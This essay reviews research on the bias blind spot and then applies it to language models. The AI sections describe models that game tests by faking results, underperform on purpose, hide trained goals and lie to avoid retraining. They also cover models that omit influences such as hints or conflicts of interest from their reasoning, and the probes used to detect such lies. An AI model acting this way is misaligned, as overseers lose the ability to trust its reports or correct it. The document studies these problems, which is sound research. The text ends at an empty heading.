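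Students in Plowman's iPhone study placed a friend at the average and only themselves below it. People also know their close friends well, so if knowing a person well were enough to remove the effect of a general statement, the students should have judged the friend as favourably as themselves.

The result for procrastination is even harder to explain by wording. The airport travellers read about procrastination, fear of public speaking and the planning fallacy in the same questionnaire as the other items, but showed no gap between their ratings of themselves and of others on any of these three. They also thought the seven new biases, most of which are easy to notice, were almost as common among their fellow travellers as the original eight (5.66 against 5.89 out of 9). So people can accept that a tendency is common and that they share it. The larger American replications found a gap for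 the three failings, but a smaller one than for the biases.

The gap also appeared in the supposed test of social intelligence, where students judged a specific partner and had read only that "some people" favour tests on which they do well. The gap was smaller when the question repeated the term "self-protective" from the description, although repetition should have made it larger. The difference between the two questions may have been due to chance.

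Pronin, Gilovich and Ross describe studies in which Epley and Dunning (2000) asked students to predict how they and the average student would act when self-interest was at stake, for example in buying flowers for a campus charity drive. The students expected self-interest to affect others considerably and themselves very little. They were generally right about others but wrong about themselves. The students didn't have to say outright that people are selfish, and their predictions about flowers could be compared with actual purchases.

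### Where participants said they had looked

For their second experiment, Mandel and colleagues took the questions about introspection from Pronin and Kugler. They also asked participants how much they had considered the way people generally behave.

| Evidence consulted (1 to 7) | Judging oneself | Judging others |
|---|---|---|
| Thoughts and motives | 4.38 | 4.35 |
| How people generally behave | 4.67 | 4.80 |

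Pronin and Kugler's participants had reported relying more on introspection when judging themselves and more on general behaviour when judging others. Mandel and colleagues' participants said they relied more on general behaviour in both cases, though the difference was smaller when they judged themselves. From these answers, Mandel and colleagues scored how much more each person favoured introspection for themselves than for others. This score correlated 0.11 with the size of the blind spot, which gives the 1% figure (0.11 squared is about 0.01). After adjustment for cognitive ability and open-mindedness, the remaining relationship could have been due to chance.

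The result does fail to replicate the earlier pattern, but the question is a poor measure of introspection. Participants said they had introspected on a stranger's thoughts almost exactly as much as on their own. Nobody can do that, so they must have meant something like imagining what the stranger might think.

Mandel and colleagues also tested whether people with a large blind spot are right to think themselves less biased than others. As West and colleagues had found, people of higher cognitive ability had slightly larger blind spots (a correlation of 0.20 in both experiments). In the first experiment this was because they rated their own bias lower, and in the second because they rated other people's bias higher.

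The participants in the second experiment had also done tasks that measured the six biases. In the anchoring task, those who first considered whether the tallest redwood was taller or shorter than 85 feet guessed that it was 190 feet tall on average, and those who considered 1,000 feet guessed 845. People who claimed to be less prone to anchoring than others were not detectably less affected by the number. The same was true of the other biases except the halo effect, the tendency to let one good quality colour one's view of the rest. People with a larger blind spot for the halo effect showed less of it.

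### How much each explanation can carry

Between the first two surveys of 2002, Pronin and colleagues added the word "some" to the descriptions and changed the comparison group, and the gap fell by 44%. Mandel and colleagues found similar gaps for the two kinds of description, which suggests that the added word had little effect. Describing a tendency at all may still raise ratings of others. But people also exempt themselves when they predict behaviour, so the wording can at most widen a gap that exists without it.

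Disagreement could account for much of the bias that political opponents see in one another. If Kelly is right, they would still see some bias in one another even if they all reasoned perfectly. Disagreement explains less of why people see themselves as less biased than their allies, or than strangers in an airport.

Self-enhancement and the difficulty of noticing one's biases are hard to separate, and it may be a mistake to look for the percentage each contributes. If people deny a bias only when they both want to be free of it and can't see it in themselves, removing either condition would remove the whole gap. Procrastination roughly fits this account, since people presumably want to be free of it but can hardly fail to notice it.

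Anchoring is a useful case because it is hard to notice and not very shameful. In Mandel and colleagues' second experiment, the gap for anchoring was 0.53 points, nearly as large as the 0.57 for taking credit for success and blaming failure on circumstances. Participants did not rate how shameful the biases were, and some people may be embarrassed to think that a stray number could sway them. But if most are not, failing to notice a bias can produce a substantial gap even when vanity contributes little.

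## Whether knowing about the blind spot helps people correct for it

Someone who accepts that introspection misses many influences might hope to allow for them, as a driver who knows that her speedometer reads 5 km/h too low can keep to a limit of 50 by holding the needle at 45. The driver can do this without seeing the fault because she knows its direction and size.

Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke used the term "mental contamination" for unwanted judgements, feelings or actions that result from mental processes a person is unaware of or can't control. In *Mental Contamination and Mental Correction* (1994), they argued that to correct for it, a person has to notice the influence, want to correct for it, know which way and how far it moved their judgement, and be able to adjust by that amount.

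Suppose a candidate's accent led an interviewer to give him 66 marks out of 100 when she would otherwise have given him 70. The blind spot usually keeps her from noticing. She searches her thoughts, finds no prejudice, and sees nothing to correct. Wanting to be fair doesn't help, because she believes she already was.

Now suppose a friend convinces her that accents lower interviewers' marks, and she decides to compensate. Her remaining error is

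marks added − marks lost.

Suppose an assessor gives a candidate 66 instead of 70 because of his accent. If she adds 2 marks to correct for this, he gets 68, which is still 2 too low. If she overestimates the accent's effect and adds 10, he gets 76, which is 6 too high and further from 70 than her original mark. Adding marks helps only if she adds fewer than 8, twice what the accent cost him.

She also has to decide whose marks to change. If the accent lowered the marks of half the foreign candidates by 8 each and had no effect on the rest, the average loss is again 4. Adding 4 to every foreign candidate's mark removes the group's average disadvantage, but leaves half of the marks 4 too low and the rest 4 too high. To do better, she would have to know which candidates she had misjudged, and she can't learn that by introspection. Even the average has to come from another source, such as a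 comparison with marks from people who read transcripts of the same interviews.

### What warnings achieve

Researchers have often warned people about an influence and then checked whether it still affected them. In a review of this work quoted in the blog post *Overcoming Bias*, Wilson and Brekke found that some warnings removed the influence, some led people to adjust too little or too much, and some made no difference.

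One example of overcorrection involves people who have just been thinking about kindness for an unrelated reason. They tend to rate a stranger as kinder than they otherwise would, but when experimenters draw their attention to the earlier thoughts, they often rate the stranger as *less* kind than they otherwise would. Other priming effects have since failed to replicate, so this one needs new tests before anyone relies on it.

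The blog post suggests that economists might see a mixture of undercorrection and overcorrection as evidence that people are rational, presumably because the errors could cancel out. Even if the errors cancel out across many people, that doesn't help a candidate whose own mark is wrong.

Pronin's chapter in *Advances in Experimental Social Psychology* suggests that warnings fail because they tell people what a bias does without telling them that it works unnoticed. Someone who has heard that high anchors raise people's guesses may check for a pull towards the high number, feel none, and leave her guess unchanged. Pronin thinks a warning should work better if people also learn that they wouldn't feel the pull even if the anchor had changed their guess.

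Another approach is to have people imagine how they would have judged different evidence, which introspection can't show them. Charles Lord and colleagues (1984) told some participants to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had supported the other side of the issue. This reduced bias more than telling people to be as fair as possible. Participants could follow the instruction without detecting any bias in themselves.

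### Teaching people about introspection

Pronin and Kugler tested whether learning about the limits of introspection removes the blind spot. They told students that the study was about how well people understand scientific information. Some students read an article called "Unaware of Our Unawareness", supposedly from the journal *Science*. It described classic experiments on influences that people fail to notice, and explained that people rely on introspection when they shouldn't. The other students read an unrelated scientific article. All the students then compared their own susceptibility to various biases with that of their classmates, in what they thought was a separate experiment.

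Students who had read the unrelated article rated themselves as less biased than their classmates, as people usually do. Those who had read about introspection showed no such gap, and the difference between the two groups was statistically significant.

This experiment is better evidence that trust in introspection contributes to the blind spot than people's reports of how they reached their ratings, because the researchers changed what students believed about introspection. But the article the students read could have worked more simply, in the way Mandel and colleagues think questionnaires do. After reading that people are swayed without knowing it, a student may conclude that this includes her and raise her rating without changing how she judges herself in any particular case.

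The experiment measured how biased students thought they were, but not how biased their judgements were. A student could rate herself as no less biased than her classmates and still favour her friends as much as before. Pronin wrote in her earlier review that it was still an open question whether this kind of education leads people to correct their biases.

A more modest rating is not necessarily more accurate. The article drew on research that included Bargh and colleagues' 1996 work, whose slow-walking result later failed to replicate. A vivid but mistaken example could make students more modest just as well as a sound one.

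Pronin's chapter describes a 2002 experiment in which Leanne Son Hing and colleagues made people with high levels of unconscious prejudice aware of it. These people then behaved with less prejudice than people whose unconscious prejudice was low, so they may have overcorrected. They had learned about a specific prejudice of their own, which is more useful for correction than learning that introspection is unreliable.

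### Knowingly using a biased method

People who recognise that their method is biased may still not conclude that their judgement is biased. *People Claim Objectivity After Knowingly Using Biased Strategies* (Hansen, Gerbasi and colleagues, 2014) reports three experiments. In one, people took a test, learned they had done badly, and then assessed the test's quality. The researchers led some of them to concentrate on the test's weaknesses and others to use an objective method, and let the rest choose. Those who used the biased method rated it as relatively biased and gave biased assessments, but still described themselves as relatively objective.

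In the other two experiments, participants rated 80 paintings for artistic merit from 1 to 9. According to Pacific Standard's *What, Me Biased?*, half of the participants pressed a button to see an artist's name before each rating. For half of the paintings, they saw a famous name, usually the real painter's. For the rest, they saw a name the researchers had taken from a phone book. The other participants saw no names.

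Participants who saw no names rated the two sets of paintings equally, but those who saw the names gave higher ratings to the paintings with famous names. The 74 Princeton students in the first of these experiments agreed that seeing names could bias people, but those who saw the names considered their own ratings as objective as the other students considered theirs.

In a study of 85 adults recruited online, the researchers added an explicit warning that people might rate paintings by famous artists more highly regardless of quality. They also asked participants beforehand how biased they expected the rating method to make them. The warning did not prevent the bias. Afterward, participants who had seen the artists' names thought they had been more objective than they had expected to be.

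The participants can't all have been right about how biased they were, even though the researchers had already told them what to look out for. Rating the paintings seems to have reassured them, perhaps because they remembered thinking about colours and composition, not the artists' fame.

A juror who hears testimony that the judge then rules inadmissible knows that she must disregard it and that it could sway her. If the testimony still makes the other evidence look a little stronger to her, she can sincerely say that she considered only the other evidence.

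### Advice and training

If people with a large blind spot think others are more biased than they are, they should also pay less attention to what others tell them. Scopelliti and colleagues tested this by having 178 people guess the weights of 30 household objects from pictures and dimensions. After each guess, participants saw what they believed was another participant's guess. It was really the average of two earlier people's guesses. They could then revise their own. The researchers measured how much use people made of the advice:

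weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess).

Someone who guesses 10 pounds, sees advice of 20 and settles on 12 gives the advice a weight of 0.2, because they have moved a fifth of the way towards it. People whose blind spot scores were one standard deviation below the mean gave advice an average weight of 0.223, compared with 0.164 for those one standard deviation above. People with higher scores were also more likely to ignore the advice entirely.

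The difference is small compared with how much everyone underused the advice. If a stranger's guess is as good as one's own, it deserves a weighting of about 0.5. High scorers might also have had reason to ignore more of the advice if they were better at judging weights, but the analysis did not examine this.

In another study, Scopelliti and colleagues tried to reduce the fundamental attribution error (the tendency to explain people's behavior too much by their character). Of 297 participants, some read an article that described the error, gave examples and suggested how to avoid it, while the others read an equally long article about trust. Everyone then answered nine questions designed to bring out the error. The researchers' regression implies that reading about the error reduced errors by about 30%.

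The training had a detectable effect only on people with blind spot scores below 2.55, a cutoff well above the average of 1.48 in the researchers' earlier samples. The researchers concluded that a large blind spot may make it harder to learn from such training. People who don't think they are biased may well not bother to use what they were taught.

People with a large blind spot may instead have gained less from the training because they would have made fewer errors without it. In the same regression, each additional point on the blind spot scale went with about 14% fewer errors among people who had read the article about trust, while the number of errors hardly varied with the blind spot among people who had received the training.

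More intensive training can also reduce the blind spot itself. Scopelliti and colleagues cite a 2014 project by Symborski and colleagues that reduced it by as much as 39%. Participants worked through scenarios in which they could show the blind spot, then received critical feedback and training. In 2015, Carey Morewedge and colleagues reported that training games also reduced other biases, including the fundamental attribution error.

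Feedback of this kind may work better than a general warning because a player learns which mistake she has just made and in which direction. An interviewer rarely gets such feedback, because she doesn't find out how a rejected candidate would have done in the job.

### Hiding the information instead

In the painting experiments, not seeing the names reduced bias more than knowing about their effect did. Participants who never saw the names rated the two sets equally, without having to detect or correct a bias in themselves. Pronin told Princeton Alumni Weekly that limiting people's exposure to potentially biasing information is the most effective defence against bias.

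Teachers hide information that could bias them when they mark essays without names, and orchestras do the same when they hold auditions behind a screen. In a well-known 2000 study, Claudia Goldin and Cecilia Rouse estimated that screens made women more likely to advance from the preliminary rounds of American orchestra auditions. However, many of their estimates were imprecise, and women seemed to do worse behind a screen in semi-finals. A jury can't respond to a player's sex if it doesn't know it, but the study is weaker evidence of how much difference screens make than people often suppose.

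A teaching exercise from the Association for Psychological Science presents three policies for keeping job candidates' politics out of hiring. Interviewers could remain unaware of a candidate's politics, sign a statement that they will give priority to skills, or attend a short seminar on the blind spot. On Wilson and Brekke's account, signing the statement can strengthen an interviewer's wish to be fair, but it doesn't help her notice when she isn't. The seminar may persuade her that she could be biased, but she still won't know which candidates she has rated too low. An interviewer who doesn't know the candidates' politics doesn't need the statement or the seminar, because she has no reaction to their politics to correct for.

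Commitments can reduce bias if they are specific enough. Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen (2005) asked people to choose between a man and a woman for the job of police chief. People tended to decide that the job required whatever strengths the man had. According to Pronin's chapter, those most confident in their own objectivity were especially likely to discriminate. The discrimination disappeared when people had to settle the criteria before learning the candidates' sex. They could no longer adjust the criteria to suit the man, whether or not they would have noticed themselves doing it.

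Rules can also remove the influence itself. A judge with a financial stake in a case has to withdraw even if she is sure she could decide it fairly. Pronin's chapter cites research showing that doctors received an average of six gifts a year from drug companies and met their representatives four times a month. A hospital can ban such gifts without convincing each doctor that they affect her prescriptions.

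These procedures work only if someone suspects in advance which information will cause bias, and if the judge can do without that information. A panel can remove names from written applications, but it can't hide an accent in a spoken interview. It could give transcripts to a second marker, who would then miss anything useful in how the candidate spoke. Hiding names also won't remove a bias already built into the marking scheme, such as a preference for hobbies that are common among wealthy families.

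Hertwig and colleagues (2023), in *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases*, propose research on algorithms that would conceal information likely to make people's judgements less accurate. The designers would still have to find out which information has that effect.

Where nobody can hide the information, people can sometimes learn more about themselves from others. Pronin's chapter cites studies in which close acquaintances knew better than people themselves how much time those people spent in one-to-one conversation, and in which roommates predicted better than students themselves how long the students' romances would last. But a colleague can help the interviewer only if she listens, and the blind spot makes her less likely to.

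People who trust their own objectivity are also reluctant to adopt screens and bans. Learning about the blind spot could reduce that reluctance, even if it never helps anyone correct a judgement. A doctor who accepts that she wouldn't notice a gift's effect on her has a reason to refuse all gifts. She has to act on that knowledge only once, when she adopts the rule, and doesn't need to estimate how much each gift has influenced her.

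### Testing whether knowledge made a difference

To test whether knowing about an influence helps people allow for it, researchers need four groups. In the river example, people guessed 1,000 km on average after a low anchor and 2,000 km after a high one. Suppose researchers warn two more groups about anchors. If these groups average 1,200 km after the low anchor and 1,800 km after the high one, the warning has reduced the effect from 1,000 km to 600 km. If they average 1,600 km after the low anchor and 1,400 km after the high one, they have overcorrected by 200 km. In either case, every warned participant could truthfully say that she had tried to allow for the anchor.

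Nobody can vary an adult's upbringing in an experiment. A magistrate may say that she grew up with money and makes allowances for it when she fines people who did not. Her colleagues could compare her fines with theirs in similar cases. If hers are consistently heavier for poor defendants, her allowances are probably too small, however well she understands her upbringing. If they are about the same, she may have corrected for her upbringing, or it may never have affected her fines.

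## What could lead a model to say that training did not shape its goals

Taken literally, the claim that training did not shape a model's goals is false for every language model. Training sets all of a model's weights, the adjustable numbers that start out random and at first produce only gibberish. A user can give a model a goal for one conversation, such as planning a holiday, but the model's tendency to take up users' requests also comes from training.

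People who ask whether training shaped a model's goals usually want to know only whether it gave the model a goal that differs from the one it states or the one its developers intended. Suppose developers reward a coding model whenever its programs pass a set of tests, and it ends up aiming to pass the tests by any means, including code that recognises a test and fakes the right answer. If the model says that it only wants to solve the user's problem, its actual goal differs from both the stated one and the intended one. If it says that it aims to pass tests, it has described its goal correctly, but that goal still isn't the one the developers intended.

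Whether a goal was intended depends partly on what the developers wanted. A model could therefore describe its own tendencies perfectly and still wrongly say that the developers intended them.

Suppose a user asks two models, one that aims to pass the tests and one that aims to solve the problem, whether they have any goal besides solving the problem, and both say no. That answer is evidence that a model has no other goal only if the model that aims to pass the tests was less likely to give it than the other model, which depends on what produced the answer.

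### Answers that would be the same either way

A model may be imitating how people talk about themselves, or how AI systems talk in stories and transcripts. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini 1.5 to write a short poem about elephants and explain how it had written it. The model listed six steps, ending with reading the poem aloud several times and adjusting it until it felt right, though it had no way of reading aloud. Comșa and Shanahan think by far the most likely explanation is that the model was imitating human writers' descriptions of how they work, which are common in its training text. A model could deny ulterior motives for the same reason, since people accused of having them usually deny it. Both coding models learned from many of the same books and websites, so imitation would lead them to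 the same answer.

Fine-tuning can also teach a model a particular description of itself. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced such descriptions through the published training data of small models. The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in one collection of 383 billion words and word pieces, assembled before chatbot transcripts were common. It occurs 0.28 times per billion in a later collection and about 2,664 times per billion in the example conversations used for fine-tuning.

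The finished version of one of these models denied being conscious 23 times out of 25 when Šekrst asked it directly. When she told it to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it said 19 times out of 25 that it was conscious. This suggests that the denial was a learned response to a certain kind of question. Šekrst adds that the people who compare a model's answers during training see only the text, not any inner state it might describe. They would prefer the denial just as often if it were false, and the model would deny being conscious at the same rate.

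This argument needs adjusting for goals, because goals show in behaviour, whereas consciousness may not. Developers who catch a coding model faking test results can train it to stop, or to admit what it does. But they can't do this for a goal they haven't noticed, which is the kind that worries people most. If a company trains all its models to say that they only want to help, the test-passing model will say it too. Šekrst's models were also tiny by current standards and had much less fine-tuning than leading assistants, so the rates may not apply to such assistants.

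*Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026) argues that such training does wider damage, because a model taught to misdescribe itself on one subject can't be trusted on any other. DeTure had 115 models choose a writing task purely for their own enjoyment, carry it out, and then describe what their thinking had been like. Across 4,595 conversations, the models denied having preferences in 11% and denied having experiences in 18%. A few models denied both nearly every time, while most seldom denied either. However, the study didn't test whether the models that denied most were also less accurate about their goals or abilities, so the wider claim is a conjecture. It's also unclear whether the denials were false, since a model that names a writing task when asked for one may have no preference for it.

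A model can also work out an answer from general knowledge. It may have learned that developers try to make assistants helpful and test them before release, and conclude that its own goals are probably fine. People similarly use causal theories to explain their own behaviour. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, give the example of someone who reads in a popular psychology book that people generally use a certain mental shortcut and guesses that she is using it too. She may well be right, but she hasn't noticed herself using it. General knowledge could also lead a model to the opposite answer. Having learned that some models game their tests, it might say that it probably does too. Neither answer would depend on whether the model actually games its tests.

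The model's answer could depend on the goal if the model drew its conclusion from its own behaviour. If the conversation already contains code that fakes a test result, the test-passing model might recognise what the code does and admit to it. But the user could see that in the code too, and a model that has had no chance to cheat in the conversation has no such evidence.

### When the goal itself affects the answer

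Comșa and Shanahan call a model's self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. The account of the elephant poem meets neither condition. A report can also meet the first condition without the second. Lindsey (2026) points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that a model may correctly call itself a transformer, the usual design for language models, only because it was trained to say so.

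The causal condition is slightly awkward to apply to a denial, because an absent goal can't cause an answer in the way that a present one can. Instead, the listener needs the denial to come from a process that would have led the model to mention the goal if it had one. Similarly, a silent smoke alarm is reassuring only if the alarm works. The definition in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) includes this requirement, counting a report as grounded only if changing the internal property would change the report.

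Comșa and Shanahan give an example of a report that does meet their condition. They asked an older Gemini model to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature, a setting that controls how random its choice of words is, was high or low. At a low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, called this simple and factual, and answered "low". At a high setting, it wrote something about hordes stampeding for love and answered "high". In both cases, the temperature affected the answer by affecting the sentence.

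Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that anyone could have drawn the same conclusion from the sentence. They compare the model to a patient who learns that she has a fever by reading a thermometer. They say a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. They also found that four newer models nearly always answered "high" after being told to write a crazy sentence and "low" after being told to write a factual one, whatever the real temperature setting. The models were no better at judging their own temperature than at judging one another's.

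A causal link may be enough for someone who only wants to know whether to believe a denial, even if an outsider could have found out the same thing. Song and colleagues' stricter requirement matters when the outsider has already examined the model's behaviour and wants to know whether asking the model will add anything. The link must also be strong, because if a stray instruction can override it, the answer reflects the instruction more than the model.

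Training can also produce an accurate report that doesn't depend on the goal. A coding model might learn early in fine-tuning both to solve users' problems and to say that this is all it wants. The statement is true, but it is a separate habit learned from the same examples. If later rewards shift the model's goal to passing tests, it may keep making the statement, which would then be false. Morris and Plunkett call this causal bypassing, because training causes the accurate report without going through the state it describes. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) calls a model that is right about itself in this way a correct confabulator.

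Asking a model about its state may also change that state. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight models rate how happy, interested, focused and impulsive they were during conversations, and compared the ratings with measurements of related patterns in the models' internal activity. The ratings matched the patterns measured after the question much better than those measured before it. A question about the length of the previous reply shifted the patterns about as much as the rating questions did. A goal is probably more stable than a mood, because training stores it in the weights. Still, a tendency to fake test results may have little effect on a model's internal activity until the model has code to write, and so little effect on its answer to a general question about goals.

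### Honest mistakes and lies

The test-passing model might also lie. If it has some internal representation of its goal and expects that its developers would retrain it if they knew, it could deny the goal in order to keep it, giving the same answer that the problem-solving model gives honestly. The test-passing model's answer would then depend on its goal, but because the goal gives it a reason to lie.

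In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief to achieve something. A model that is merely wrong about itself isn't doing this. To tell the two apart, researchers have to establish what the model believes and wants, which is hard from a conversation. Smith and colleagues compare some apparently deceptive models to a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may intend to mislead its owner, or may only have learned that whining opens the door. Similarly, a model rewarded in training for denying a goal may deny it without any plan to mislead.

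Some researchers avoid the question of intent by looking for statements that the model represents as false. They train a small program, called a probe, on the model's internal activity during true and false statements, and then apply it to new statements. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, tried this on models that they or others had trained to have a hidden goal and deny it. Using the probes, they could usually distinguish a model that was lying when it denied a goal from one that truthfully denied the same goal in the same words.

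In one of the exceptions, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company called Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. With users of the free service, it behaved like the original model. The lie-detection probe caught nearly all of its denials to business customers, but almost none of those to free users. The researchers suggest that in its free-service role the model doesn't "believe" it has the goal. If so, its denials to free users are sincere, even though the same model promotes Bird Labs when a business customer asks about renting computers.

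Another of their models, trained to deliberately do badly at mathematics, also denied its goal without being flagged by the probe. Once the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour, the probe flagged most of the denials. The model may have had no representation of its goal until it saw the example. A probe that fails to recognise some lies could produce a similar pattern, although the researchers found support for the first explanation by other methods.

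A lie detector can thus help to show that a denial is sincere, but not that it is true. In *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, Kaiser and Enderby (2026) used similar methods on several families of models that consistently denied being sentient. They found no clear evidence that the models internally represented these denials as false. They acknowledge that this result concerns what the models "believe" about themselves, not whether they are sentient. Likewise, a coding model that sincerely denies aiming to pass tests has no plan to mislead the user about that aim, but it may still fake the next test result.

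### How much a denial changes the probability

The calculation for the interviewer's empty search works for a model's denial too, again with invented numbers. Imagine 1,000 models, of which 200 have a goal their developers did not intend. Before asking a model anything, one should therefore put the probability that it has such a goal at 20%. Suppose that 90% of the models with such a goal deny it, and so do 98% of the models without one. (The other 2% wrongly confess, perhaps because they have learned that models often game their tests.) Then 180 models with the goal and 784 without it give a denial, and the probability that a model which denies the goal has it anyway is

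180 ÷ (180 + 784) ≈ 19%.

The denial has lowered the probability by about one percentage point. If only 40% of the models with such a goal denied it, there would be 80 false denials, and the probability would fall to

80 ÷ (80 + 784) ≈ 9%.

The two cases differ only in how often models falsely deny that training shaped their goals. A user can't learn that rate from a single model's answer, however frank it seems. Researchers can estimate it by training models to have known goals and then asking the models about those goals.

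An admission can be much more informative. In the first case, 20 models with the goal and 16 without it say they have it, so an admission raises the probability that a model has the goal from 20% to about 56%. In the second case, the probability rises to about 88%.

How much a lie detector helps depends on how many of the false denials are lies. Suppose that 150 of the 180 false denials in the first case are honest mistakes and 30 are lies. A perfect lie detector would flag only the 30 lies, leaving 934 denials, of which 150, or about 16%, come from models with an unintended goal. If 150 were lies and 30 were mistakes, that figure would be about 4%. We therefore can't tell how reassuring a clean result is without knowing how often models are wrong about themselves, as well as how often they lie.

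### Where the comparison with people holds and where it fails

A model can sincerely deny an influence that it would not have noticed, like the interviewer who finds no prejudice in her thoughts. The model can't directly compare its goals with those it would have developed under different rewards, just as the interviewer can't directly compare her judgments of accents with those she would have made if she had grown up in another town.

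But the interviewer can remember the interview and parts of her childhood, while training can change a model's weights without leaving the model any memory of being trained. Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter (2024), in *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models*, argue that models use what they have learned without keeping track of where it came from. An adult may also notice that she has changed her mind since she was 15, but a model in use has no earlier self to look back on, so it can't notice that its goals have changed.

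The "I" in a model's answer can also be misleading. Comșa and Shanahan point out that a model continues a conversation from its written record, so one model can take over another's conversation and carry on as if it had been there from the start. If it is then asked why it gave an earlier answer, it may explain a choice that a different model made. The psychology of the blind spot also may not apply to models, since a model could deny a goal for any of the reasons above without trusting its own introspections or wanting to think well of itself.

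In other respects models are much easier to study than people. Maria, who guessed the length of a river after seeing a high number, could never find out what she would have guessed after seeing a low one. Researchers can put both versions of the question to identical copies of a model, repeatedly. To study the effect of training, they can train two copies of a saved version, one with the suspect rewards and one without, and compare what each copy does with what it says about itself. Running the same model many times will show how often it denies a goal, but the repeated denials add little evidence if they all come from the same trained habit.

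Researchers can also examine a model's internal workings. Atkinson and colleagues compared two saved versions of one model. Both had learned to choose according to certain preferences, but only the later version described those preferences well. They found differences in where each version stored the preferences, and signs that the later version relied more on the same internal mechanisms to make choices and to describe them. Nobody can examine the interviewer's brain in such detail, or go back and examine it as it was before she learned her trade. For most leading models, however, only the developers have the saved versions and training data needed for the fullest comparisons.

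## Whether models name what influenced an answer

Researchers can run experiments like Nisbett and Wilson's on language models. They add a detail to a prompt, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the model's explanation mentions the detail. Often they don't need to ask for an explanation, because many recent models, known as reasoning models, write out their reasoning (a "chain of thought") before they answer.

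Suppose a model answers 500 exam questions, then answers them again with a hint that points to a wrong option. On 100 questions it switches to the hinted option, and in 40 of those its reasoning says that it used the hint. Researchers usually report

changed answers where the model acknowledges the hint ÷ all changed answers = 40 ÷ 100 = 40%.

The rate leaves out the other 400 questions, where the hint had no visible effect and the model had no influence to report, so it doesn't show how often the model follows hints. A model scores 0% if it follows one hint in a hundred and never mentions it, and 100% if it follows every hint and always mentions it.

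### Hints in exam questions

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they put misleading cues into prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert. The cues systematically changed the models' answers, but the models' explanations didn't mention the cues.

Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. By Young's account, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Explanations that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't leaving it out just to be brief. When reinforcement learning had led a model to exploit hints for reward, the model mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

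Young gave similar hints to 12 models whose weights anyone can download. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) and had little relation to model size. The rates also varied with the kind of hint.

| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged |
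|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata gives this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

The models were most likely to mention hints that involved breaking rules, and least likely to mention agreeing with an expert or with themselves. This may be because a rule-breaking hint, such as a leaked answer key, is unusual enough to prompt a comment.

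DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, almost twice what Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the new test counted a wider range of acknowledgements. Scores also depend heavily on the scoring method. Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.3% when another model judged whether its reasoning depended on the hint, but 98.9% under a method that first searched for phrases such as "professor believes". The search counts any mention of the professor as an acknowledgement, even if the model then argues for the same answer on other grounds. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

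Tests with hints are also becoming less useful. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, point out that recent models often ignore the hints, which leaves few changed answers to examine. Researchers need to find influences that still change models' answers.

### Applicants, investments and giraffes

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for such influences in decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. They had one model suggest details of an application that might matter, produced versions that differed in a single detail, and compared the decisions of seven other models. They reported a detail as an unmentioned bias if it reliably shifted decisions one way and the model cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

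Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans for applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than for otherwise identical applicants. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

Models may be right to leave religion out of some of these explanations. Changing a detail can turn some rejections into approvals and some approvals into rejections, and only the difference between the two numbers shows a preference. If 60 applicants in 1,000 gained a loan and 23 lost one, the net effect would be 3.7 percentage points, but many of the 83 changes could be due to incidental differences in wording rather than religion.

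Grok 4.1 Fast, made by xAI, mentioned one detail related to race in 67.5% of its responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Some of its responses noted an applicant's background only to call it irrelevant. Arcuschin and colleagues count that as a mention, so a model can score well on this measure even when its responses deny the influence.

Betley and colleagues studied influences that seem to come from a model's own values. In one task, they asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user said that, because of a bet, an estimate above a threshold would send money to a good cause and a lower one to a bad cause, or the other way round. Most models' estimates leaned to some extent towards the good cause.

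In one example, the good cause would get the money if Claude Opus 4.6's estimate was at or below 40 million. In a summary of its reasoning, the estimate starts at 54 million and falls to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million. As the estimate falls, the model repeatedly calls it honest and says it is ignoring the bet. A Qwen model in a similar position wrote that it should aim for a number above the threshold to support the good cause.

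In a more realistic task, models estimated how likely the AI bubble was to burst. Claude models gave a lower probability when the user was considering investing in Anthropic, which makes Claude, than when the user was considering OpenAI. They often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely said that it had affected the estimate. GPT models showed no such bias, but this doesn't mean they are more honest, because they had no bias to disclose. The researchers also developed most of their tests on Claude models, which probably makes Claude look worse than other models.

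### Asking the model afterwards

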